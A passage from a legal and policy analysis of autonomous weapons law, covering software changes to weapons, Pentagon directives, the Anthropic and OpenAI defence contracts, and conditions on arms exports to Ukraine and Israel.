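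The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews also covers weapons that a state modifies after they pass review. Taken literally, this would require a legal review of every software patch. The answers below are a reasonable reading of the texts, not official rulings.

| Change to an autonomous weapon in use | New senior review under the directive? | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch that doesn't affect targeting | No, though testers check that safety features still work | Only on a literal reading of the ICRC's guide |
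| Model retrained on new images of the same tanks | Only if the algorithm now differs substantially | Yes, if the weapon would attack different vehicles |
| Confidence threshold cut from 95% to 75% | Arguable, since the directive doesn't mention thresholds | Yes, since it changes how much doubt the weapon accepts |
| New target category | Yes, if it falls outside the approved target set | Yes |
| Higher casualty threshold in separate planning software | No | Unsettled, because states disagree about advisory software |

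Engineers could also lower the threshold to 75% through ten updates of two percentage points each, none of which looks substantial beside the version before it. But if the confidence scores are accurate, a vehicle that barely meets the threshold now has a 1 in 4 chance of being the wrong target, up from 1 in 20. The directive's wording compares the modified weapon with the one officials approved, so it should catch this gradual change as long as somebody has kept the original settings and checks against them.

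Some changes involve no software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that forces field some weapons capable of autonomous action as semi-autonomous, and that only doctrine and policy restrict them to that use. A commander could remove that restriction with an order. The directive forbids this without senior approval, unless the new use is exempt. Because the code would not change, an inspector would have to check orders and operating records to find a violation.

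On 28 September 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth signed a memo limiting repeat safety reviews of counter-drone weapons. According to the official release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that Hegseth had reissued the memo by 10 November.

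An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The published summaries mention no similar duty for an official who approves one. This gives a reviewer with doubts a reason to approve. The risk of a wrong approval is smaller for weapons that mostly shoot at machines than for weapons that attack lorries, and a base under drone attack can't wait months for permission to defend itself.

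### A public order and an unpublished doctrine

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so outsiders could not read all of the rules the president had ordered.

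A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision could lead to the deaths of civilians and American troops. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent this and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But a weapon can reliably apply a bad rule, so reliability would not answer a legal objection.

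The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. It approved the revision in April without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the text for a June report, which NDTV republished. A new chapter envisages moving from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

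The chapter is about the future and authorises no particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI, keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law, and gives more attention to reducing civilian harm than its predecessor did. But military staff plan and train from doctrine, so a change in it can prepare them for weapons that the three officials have not yet approved. The document is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018, and the Pentagon has revised it at least twice since.

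Asked about these changes, Pentagon officials said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and one told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 maintains this principle. The 2023 directive has no such rule. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it lets officials approve weapons that attack without further operator input. In November, Emil Michael, who helps approve new weapons as under secretary for research and engineering, likewise insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. How much human control either wording requires depends on who decides what is appropriate.

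### Writing the limits into statute

Because the Pentagon can replace its own directive but can't repeal a statute, senators tried in 2026 to put some limits into the annual defence bill. NOTUS reported that the Senate's version would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

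These were still proposals. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), in its July issue, reported the panel's approval, but the bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS covered it in June. The provisions would bind the Pentagon only if both chambers passed them and they became law.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. His point counts against detailed technical limits in a statute, which Congress might take years to amend. It counts less against a general duty to keep a person responsible, which Horowitz saw as a good subject for legislation. However, the bill borrows the directive's phrase about human judgment without defining it, so a future defence secretary could reinterpret the phrase, though not delete it.

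The provisions that NOTUS describes also don't settle what counts as a military objective or as direct participation in hostilities. A system could comply with all of them while applying either the American or the narrower reading of Article 52. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, likewise conclude that the Senate's measures leave important gaps in civilian protection.

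### A new target category at one in the morning

In this invented case, officials have approved an autonomous drone to attack tanks and rocket launchers. At 1 a.m. a brigade commander learns that an enemy tank battalion will refuel before attacking at 5 a.m., and asks to add "fuel tankers" to the drone's target list. Of the 20 tankers on the roads, six are going to the tanks, ten are taking heating oil to towns, and four are carrying crude oil whose sale pays for the enemy's army.

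The narrow reading allows attacks on the six. The American reading might allow attacks on ten, if the crude meets O'Connor's limits. The commander's wording of the category covers all 20.

| Who approves | Speed | Record left | Likely failure | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field commander alone | Minutes | A log entry, if the software keeps one | The category is too broad and stays on the list after the battle | Wrecked heating-oil tankers, or a leak |
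| Ministry lawyer | An hour by telephone; days for a formal review | A legal opinion in the ministry's files | The lawyer relies on the commander's facts and the minister's reading | A lawsuit, a leak or a legislative inquiry |
| Commander and independent lawyer together | An hour or two, if the lawyer is on call | Two signed sets of reasons, including for refusals | The lawyer is absent, or always agrees | An inspector compares the two records |
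| Legislature | Months | A published bill and recorded votes | The rule comes too late or is too vague | Anyone can read the rule, but not check each strike |

Letting the commander decide alone would violate the American directive as it stood in 2023, because tankers are outside the target set that officials approved. But under existing practice, if scouts find the six tankers, an operator can select them as a specific group, which makes the attack semi-autonomous and removes the need for senior review. The commander needs the broader category only if nobody knows where those six are, which is also when the drone is most likely to hit a tanker full of heating oil.

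The ministry lawyer on the telephone is a hypothetical example. In practice, the request would need approval from three senior officials and a legal review. Even the 10 days that Hegseth allows for counter-drone weapons is 60 times the four hours available. The existing emergency route is a waiver from the deputy secretary. A lawyer who answered in time could narrow the category to tankers within a kilometre of the tanks. The drone would then probably spare most of the heating oil, whichever reading of the law the lawyer applied to the crude.

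Giving an independent lawyer a veto over the commander's request is also a hypothetical example. American military lawyers can object to a change but can't block it, and Sweden's delegation reviews weapons projects, not requests from the battlefield. The Dutch red card holder had a veto at Hawija but lacked the staff and information to use it well. If a lawyer had approved all 200 requests, an inspector could not tell from that number whether the commanders had been careful or the lawyer had reviewed their requests carelessly. Reading a sample of the signed reasons would help, which is a good argument for requiring them for approvals as well as refusals.

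No legislature is known to approve individual target categories, and none could do so by 5 a.m. A legislature could decide in advance which categories a commander may never add, and who may add the others in an emergency. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) suggest a more modest role, in which members question defence officials about their use of AI in targeting and the safeguards for civilians. Questions asked afterwards would not save the heating-oil tankers that night, but they might reveal the category before another strike.

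A combination would work better than any of the four alone. The legislature could set the outer limits, and the commander and lawyer could make changes within them that lapsed at 6 a.m. unless renewed. Hegseth's counter-drone memo already provides for time-limited approvals. Each change would also need a named person responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues include an accountable officer in the chain of command in their plan for defence, and treat the mission plan as a legal instrument that software can check.

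All four arrangements assume the drone can already recognise a tanker. If it can't, the commander needs a retrained model, which perhaps only the supplier's engineers can provide. Trump's June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can materially change a military AI system without federal knowledge and approval. That stops a supplier from altering the target list on its own, but it doesn't ensure that an engineer will be available if the commander needs one at one in the morning.

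## The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

A supplier can restrict how a military uses its AI by writing limits into the contract. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over two such limits, and on the same day it agreed with OpenAI on different terms. Both companies said they opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons run by their models. They differed over whether the contract should ban these uses outright or tie the ban to what the law and Pentagon policy required.

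### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

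That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the department buys AI services.

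Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded draft wording by email for three months. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things "that existing law was not written to address". He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work as a danger to national security, or to treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

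Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal documents on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

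### One word in two statutes

Hegseth used two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

In August 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic on the older law. It found that Anthropic did not fit the definition, that officials had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that they had punished it for criticising the government.

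On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the newer law, by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of anything Anthropic said in public. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

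On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought the court would probably grant it. Unless the court reverses the September ruling, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain.

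The majority's reasoning could also apply to other developers. If a developer trained a model to refuse help with attacks on objects that only earn money for an enemy, because the developer considered the ICRC's reading correct, that training could count as manipulation on the majority's view. This would be so even if the developer acted in good faith and told the Pentagon about it. The defence secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available, but the court accepted both findings in Anthropic's case. An American company that wants to sell a system with such refusals therefore has good reason to get the Pentagon's agreement to each one first.

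### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives extracts from its contract, including wording the two sides added on 2 March. OpenAI says the deal has more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. The table compares the extracts with Anthropic's position, and the last two rows describe how Anthropic was already supplying Claude.

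| Matter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military uses, with two exclusions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
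| Other high-stakes decisions | No exclusion in the final dispute | None that the same laws and policies reserve for a person |
| Where the model runs | On systems of the Pentagon or its contractors | In the cloud only, with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
| Company's role after delivery | Answers feedback and requests | Updates its filters and has cleared staff involved |

OpenAI's surveillance clause is broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because it isn't limited to "mass" surveillance. It also expressly covers personal data that the government buys. OpenAI's weapons clause is much narrower than Anthropic's, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve weapons that attack without further input from an operator. If they approved such a weapon, the clause might not stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

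OpenAI says its models can't power fully autonomous weapons, mainly because such a weapon would need the model on board and the company supplies it only through the cloud. This argument is sensible for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but less convincing for a weapon that has a reliable data link or receives its targets before launch.

### Does the contract freeze the law?

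OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". It claims that if the government later loosened them, the Pentagon would still have to use the model within the old standards. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

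Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording doesn't freeze the law. A reference to "applicable law" normally changes as the law does. If a lease requires a tenant to obey applicable fire regulations, the tenant has to follow next year's regulations too. A fixed reference instead means one text as it stood on one date. Lawyers call a term that fixes the law this way a freezing clause. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and experts whom Howard and Versweyveld consulted had never seen one in American government procurement.

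The only date in the extracts is 25 January 2023, the date of Directive 3000.09. It appears in a sentence saying that, under the directive, AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing. Howard and Versweyveld read this sentence as describing current policy without adding a promise. That may go too far, because the sentence contains the word "must" and a court might assume that the parties included the date for a reason. But even a reading generous to OpenAI would lock in only the testing rules as of that date. The clause about human control has no date, so the Pentagon could loosen it by changing its own policy.

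Some of the court cases they cite fit better than others. The closest is *Winstar*, a 1996 Supreme Court decision about savings banks that had promised the government to comply with "all applicable statutes". They say the Court read this as a promise to obey future laws too. They also rely on a 1911 case in which honoring a couple's lifetime railway passes would have broken a law Congress later passed against free travel. A looser weapons directive wouldn't create that conflict, since the Pentagon could follow it and still keep a promise to use one company's model more cautiously. So a fixed limit on the use of a product seems possible in principle, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have obtained one in the text it published, although the unpublished parts may contain more.

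The question became practical in June 2026, when Trump ordered a new version of the directive, a little over three months after OpenAI announced the deal.

### Freezing the words but not the reading

Even a well-drafted date would do little about humanitarian law, because governments often change their reading of it without changing the words. Suppose the Pentagon had bought a model before the boat strikes. On 6 September 2025, the day after OLC signed its opinion, an officer asks the model to help plan an attack on a boat carrying cocaine. A coast guard ship is close enough to stop the boat. The contract could contain any one of these invented clauses.

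| Clause | Effect on the request |
|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Allowed, because officials treat OLC's opinion as the law |
| Any use that was lawful on 1 July 2025 | Probably allowed, because officials can say that OLC only explained what the law already was |
| Only attacks that the Pentagon's July 2023 manual permits | Disputed, because the answer depends on whether there is an armed conflict |
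| No attacks on boats that a coast guard ship could stop | Barred, whatever the law permits |

The second clause fails because lawyers normally present a legal opinion as a statement of existing law. A developer that wanted to keep an older reading would have to name the document that contains it and say who decides disputes about the document. The last clause avoids this problem because it doesn't mention the law. Anthropic's exclusions worked the same way, so no new opinion or directive could loosen them. This also explains much of the Pentagon's objection. In a memo supporting the designation, Michael complained of terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department).

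### Who can change the model after delivery

Michael also claimed in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might "drift" as the company added new data, and that it might contain back doors.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) denies the government's claim that the company has continuing access to Claude after deployment. Anthropic says it can't see how anyone uses the model in the Pentagon's classified systems and has no technical means to disable or change it there. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California supported the denial. To change a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before it replaces the old one. A monitor in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, gives prompts a risk score,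 but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. The court found this evidence unrebutted and said the government had backed away from its claim.

Anthropic therefore has its influence before delivery, through training, which can restrict how an agency uses the model. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The exclusions for the Pentagon, however, were only written terms. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic could not have blocked it and might never have known.

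OpenAI kept more control than Anthropic had. It runs the model in the cloud with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests or answers, which it can update at any time. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearance are also "in the loop", though the company doesn't explain whether they can stop a request. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of having continuing access, which Anthropic lacked, yet accepted an arrangement that openly gives OpenAI some. This may be because OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon had less reason to fear how it would use its access.

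With that access, OpenAI could in theory encode a reading of humanitarian law, for example by adding a classifier that blocks requests to plan attacks on oil tankers whose cargo only earns money. The Pentagon would probably reply that its own lawyers consider some of these attacks lawful and that the contract allows use for all lawful purposes. The published extracts don't say who would settle the disagreement. The classifier would presumably also need the federal approval that Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires for material changes.

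### Why the government claims the final word

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the main democratic argument, that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

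The law of war supports the same conclusion, because the United States has treaty duties and its commanders can face prosecution, while a company that vetoed an attack would usually not be held accountable for either the attack or the failure to carry it out. A veto could even make the law harder to obey. If a model were the best tool available for checking whether a house was empty, a supplier's ban on using it in targeting could deprive the commander of a feasible precaution.

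The Pentagon's best evidence of a private veto is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to an exclusion. Anthropic apparently meant this as flexibility, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But an officer under missile attack can't wait for a company's permission. An exclusion fixed in advance is safer in this respect than one with exceptions by request, because the officer can plan around it.

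Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He didn't identify the executive or the concern. Nobody at the company tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

### What a developer can add

A developer knows things about its model that a buyer may not. Amodei said the two exclusions came from how Claude behaves, including where it fails, and not from any wish to second-guess the military. The Pentagon tests models too, so this advantage is partial, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in its reputation for caution. Still, if the maker of a product says it isn't reliable enough to select people to kill, a careful buyer would want a very good reason to use it that way. The warning also matters legally, because a weapons review has to consider whether a weapon can distinguish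 civilians from fighters well enough.

A company is also normally free to turn down business. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and told the appeals court that if the two can't agree, "they should not work together". The California court likewise considered the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. The dispute in court is about whether the government may also keep Anthropic out of other contractors' defence work.

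The most ambitious argument is that a developer can act as a check when the law is unclear or changing. After OLC approved the boat strikes in secret, an outside body able to refuse would have been valuable. But one supplier is a weak check. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors, and OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of the deadline. A company can also change its policy without consulting anyone, and might one day refuse to help with the lawful defence of an ally.

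These arguments support different powers. A developer is well placed to say which tasks its model can't do reliably and to refuse to sell it for them. It has a much weaker claim to decide for a government whether an oil tanker is a military objective.

### Limits that left targeting law alone

Anthropic's exclusions were policy limits, like a rule of engagement that is stricter than the law, except that a supplier had written them. The company didn't argue that humanitarian law bans autonomous weapons, and it offered no reading of Article 52 or of direct participation that differed from the Pentagon's. Amodei said in his public statement of 26 February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas,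 and not operational decision-making".

Anthropic's two exclusions would have made no difference to most of the strikes described so far. Neither would have applied if a human planner had asked Claude to help with an attack on Islamic State's oil trucks, an Iranian bridge or a boat in the Caribbean, as long as people chose the target and ordered the attack. OpenAI's terms would also have allowed its models to help with any attack that the government considered lawful. A model that enforced Anthropic's exclusion on autonomous weapons would have refused to run a drone that chose its own targets, even if every target was an enemy tank. OpenAI's clause would have barred a model from running the same drone only if the law or Pentagon policy required a person to control it.

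### What the law may require of companies and their staff

Humanitarian law mainly binds states and organised armed groups, and lawyers disagree about whether it binds companies directly. The ICRC says a business must respect humanitarian law if its activities are closely linked to an armed conflict. The UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights also call on companies to respect it in wartime.

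Individual managers and engineers have clearer duties, because a civilian can commit a war crime or assist in one. Bruno Tesch's firm supplied the poison gas used at Auschwitz. In 1946 a British military court convicted him and his deputy but acquitted the firm's technician, who had no power over the supply. The case was extreme, but prosecutors still ask what a supplier's staff knew and whether their help made a difference. Courts differ on whether knowledge is enough to convict. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which can try people but not companies, generally requires that the accused helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

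A contract for "all lawful purposes" would not protect an engineer who knew that a particular attack was unlawful and helped with it anyway. How a company delivers its model affects how much its staff are likely to know. Anthropic's employees couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so they could hardly have known about a particular attack from the system itself. OpenAI's cleared staff may be able to see and do more, so they would have a better chance of stopping a misuse and less excuse for failing to stop it.

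Staff who work closely with armed forces may also lose their protection from attack. Under the ICRC's guidance, an engineer who trains a general model is helping to build military capacity and remains protected as a civilian. If the same engineer adjusts a drone's software to find the tankers supplying a specific tank battalion, that work is probably an integral part of a specific operation. The enemy could then lawfully target the engineer while the work lasted, subject to the other rules on attack. The Pentagon's broader test would probably lead to the same result. A company that promises to keep its experts in the loop should tell them this before they agree to work with the forces.

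## Conditions on exported weapons and software

States that export weapons try to limit how foreign governments use them, much as Anthropic tried to limit how its own government used a model. These states have more ways to enforce their limits than Anthropic did, because they can alter a weapon before delivery and stop sending parts afterwards.

### A promise and a modified launcher

In June 2022 the United States began sending Ukraine HIMARS, truck-mounted rocket launchers. President Biden said they were for defence and not to "strike into Russia", and Ukraine agreed. Newser's *US Didn't Buy Ukraine's Promise on Supplied Weapons*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from that December, says Ukraine kept its promise. The Journal also reported that the Pentagon had secretly modified the launchers before delivery. According to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range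 ATACMS Missiles*, the modification prevented them from firing any version of ATACMS, an American ballistic missile with a range of nearly 200 miles. The German broadcaster DW noted that it would have blocked longer-range missiles even if Ukraine had bought them elsewhere.

A promise leaves the decision with the recipient. A Ukrainian commander could have broken it and risked losing further deliveries. The modification removed that choice, but it also blocked attacks that the promise allowed, such as ATACMS strikes on Russian positions in Crimea, which is Ukrainian territory under international law. The Defense Post reported that Ukraine wanted the missiles for such targets.

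An analyst told DW that the United States could undo the modification. Biden later agreed to supply ATACMS, and Ukraine fired its first in October 2023, so the Americans had presumably undone the modification on some launchers or sent different ones. In November 2024, Biden allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS into Russia.

The Trump administration tightened control again in spring 2025 without changing the equipment. Under an unannounced Pentagon procedure, only Defence Secretary Hegseth could authorise long-range strikes on Russia, and he turned down at least one request, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Pentagon has been blocking Ukraine from long-range strikes on Russia for months* (2025). The procedure also let the United States veto strikes with Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile, because Ukraine needed American targeting data to use it. By November 2025, Ukraine said it was again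 firing ATACMS at targets inside Russia.

Officials gave strategic reasons for these limits, saying they wanted to reduce the risk of escalation and leave room for talks with the Kremlin, according to i24NEWS's *Pentagon blocks Ukraine's use of long-range missiles against Russia*. None of the limits came from humanitarian law, under which a Russian military airfield is a military objective on either side of the border.

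Suppliers sometimes combine the two kinds of limit. When the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023, Ukraine promised not to use them in towns, where they would endanger many civilians, or on Russian territory. The promise about towns reduced the risk of unlawful attacks, but the one about Russian territory had nothing to do with the law of targeting, since soldiers in a trench are as lawful a target in Russia as in Ukraine.

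### What the law requires of a supplier

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets two tests for states that have joined it. Article 6 forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows, when authorising it, that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed against civilian objects. If Article 6 doesn't rule out an export, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the arms could help commit a serious violation of humanitarian law, and to consider measures that would reduce the risk. The state must refuse the export if the remaining risk is "overriding", a word the treaty doesn't define.

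The exporter must choose a reading of humanitarian law before applying either test. Suppose a buyer has announced that it will bomb oil trucks whose only value to its enemy is the money they earn. An exporter that considers the trucks civilian objects has strong evidence of a planned violation, while one that shares the American view that war-sustaining objects can be military targets may consider the campaign lawful.

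The Arms Trade Treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms, from tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition and parts. A targeting program sold on its own doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, though national and European control lists include some military software.

European Union members must also follow a common position on arms exports, which they revised in 2025. The Dutch government says it bans licences where there is a "clear risk" that the recipient could use the goods to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian law. Britain's licensing criteria include a similar test.

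The United States signed the treaty but told the UN in 2019 that it would not ratify it. Its Arms Export Control Act lets buyers use American weapons only for purposes such as legitimate self-defence and internal security, and requires American consent before they pass the weapons on. In February 2024 Biden added a requirement for written assurances that recipients would obey humanitarian law. That May the State Department found it reasonable to assess that Israel had in some instances used American weapons in ways inconsistent with that law, but it accepted Israel's assurances as credible. Trump cancelled the requirement in February 2025, though the statute remains in force.

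Two general duties also apply. The first is to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions, a duty whose scope the United States disputes. In April 2024 the International Court of Justice declined to order Germany to stop arming Israel, but reminded all states of their obligations to avoid the risk that recipients might use transferred arms to violate the Conventions. The second is not to knowingly assist another state's unlawful act. This rule can cover both arms transfers and help between coalition allies. A supplier may not know about a recipient's violations when it sends the first shipment, but once investigators have published evidence, ignorance becomes harder to claim with each later shipment.

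### The Dutch courts and the F-35

The Netherlands hosts one of three regional warehouses for American-owned parts for the F-35, a combat aircraft that Israel has used over Gaza. In 2016 the Dutch trade minister issued a permanent licence for deliveries to Israel and other users. After October 2023 the minister reassessed the licence and left it unchanged, and Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued.

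They lost in the district court, but on 12 February 2024 the appeal court ordered the state to stop the exports within days, because it found a clear risk that Israel would use the parts in serious violations of humanitarian law. According to the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2024), a letter to parliament, the judgment would allow a new licence if Israel faced a wider regional war and kept its F-35s out of operations in Gaza. After Iran attacked Israel that April, the government considered the first condition met and discussed the second with Israel, but the talks did not lead to an agreement that reopened the exports.

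The Dutch government would have struggled to verify that Israel was meeting such a condition. The same spare part works in a jet defending Tel Aviv or one bombing Gaza, so the Dutch would have had to rely on Israel's word. Software could in principle enforce the limit by tracking the aircraft's location, but Israel would then have had to fly a jet that another government had barred from a battlefield next to Israel's border.

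On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court (2025) partly reversed the result. It held that a minister may reassess a licence when circumstances change but doesn't have to. A minister who does reassess it must apply the treaty and the European criteria, and deliveries must stop if there is a clear risk of serious violations. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court that the minister had used the wrong test, but held that the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself. It gave the minister six weeks to make that assessment, and the claimants could challenge the outcome in court again.

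The ruling restricts a minister more if they examine the recipient's conduct than if they don't. The Dutch government says that once a reassessment begins, the minister cannot consider wider foreign-policy interests, so a minister who wants to protect an alliance has a reason never to begin one.

The Dutch government kept Israel excluded. In November, ministers explained in *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025) that a month-old ceasefire was too recent to judge, and promised another reassessment within six months. They kept the exclusion again in May 2026, according to the government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026).

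PAX says that no Dutch F-35 parts have gone directly to Israel since the appeal court's order, but parts could still arrive indirectly because the Netherlands exports them to the United States and other F-35 countries. When the finished aircraft's destination is unknown, Dutch officials assess the United States as the recipient. The government told parliament in 2024 that newly made Dutch parts were unlikely to be reaching Israeli jets at that time, but it relied on confidential data. Some Dutch firms are the only source of a component, so stopping all exports would have halted F-35 production worldwide until the programme found replacements.

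According to Castanet's *Dutch high court orders government to reevaluate license to export F-35 fighter*, the state's lawyers argued that even the direct ban was effectively meaningless because the Americans would deliver the parts anyway. If they were right, the ban limited Dutch involvement but did not ground any Israeli jets. The ban can still matter legally because a state is responsible for its own assistance.

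### Britain accepts the risk and keeps supplying

In September 2024 the British government concluded from its own assessment that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law, and suspended about 30 export licences. It based this conclusion mainly on restrictions on aid and the treatment of detainees. It could not reach a firm conclusion on Israel's attacks, partly because outsiders lacked the information. A supplier that wanted to judge a buyer's targeting strike by strike would have the same difficulty.

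The suspension did not cover F-35 parts sent to a worldwide pool of spares that Israel also draws on. Ministers feared that stopping these shipments would disrupt the whole F-35 programme and harm international security. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception.

The High Court refused permission for the case in June 2025, calling the issue "a matter for the executive" (Johnson, 2025, *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*). The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that November. Its *Press Summary* (2025) explains that two of the three grounds failed because the minister had never claimed to apply the normal licensing criteria to the exception. Britain could therefore find a clear risk and still set aside the rule that would normally have required it to refuse the exports.

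The Dutch Supreme Court and the British courts both left it to ministers to assess whether Israel had broken the law in Gaza. The Dutch court told the minister which test to apply, while the British courts let the minister depart from the test for security reasons.

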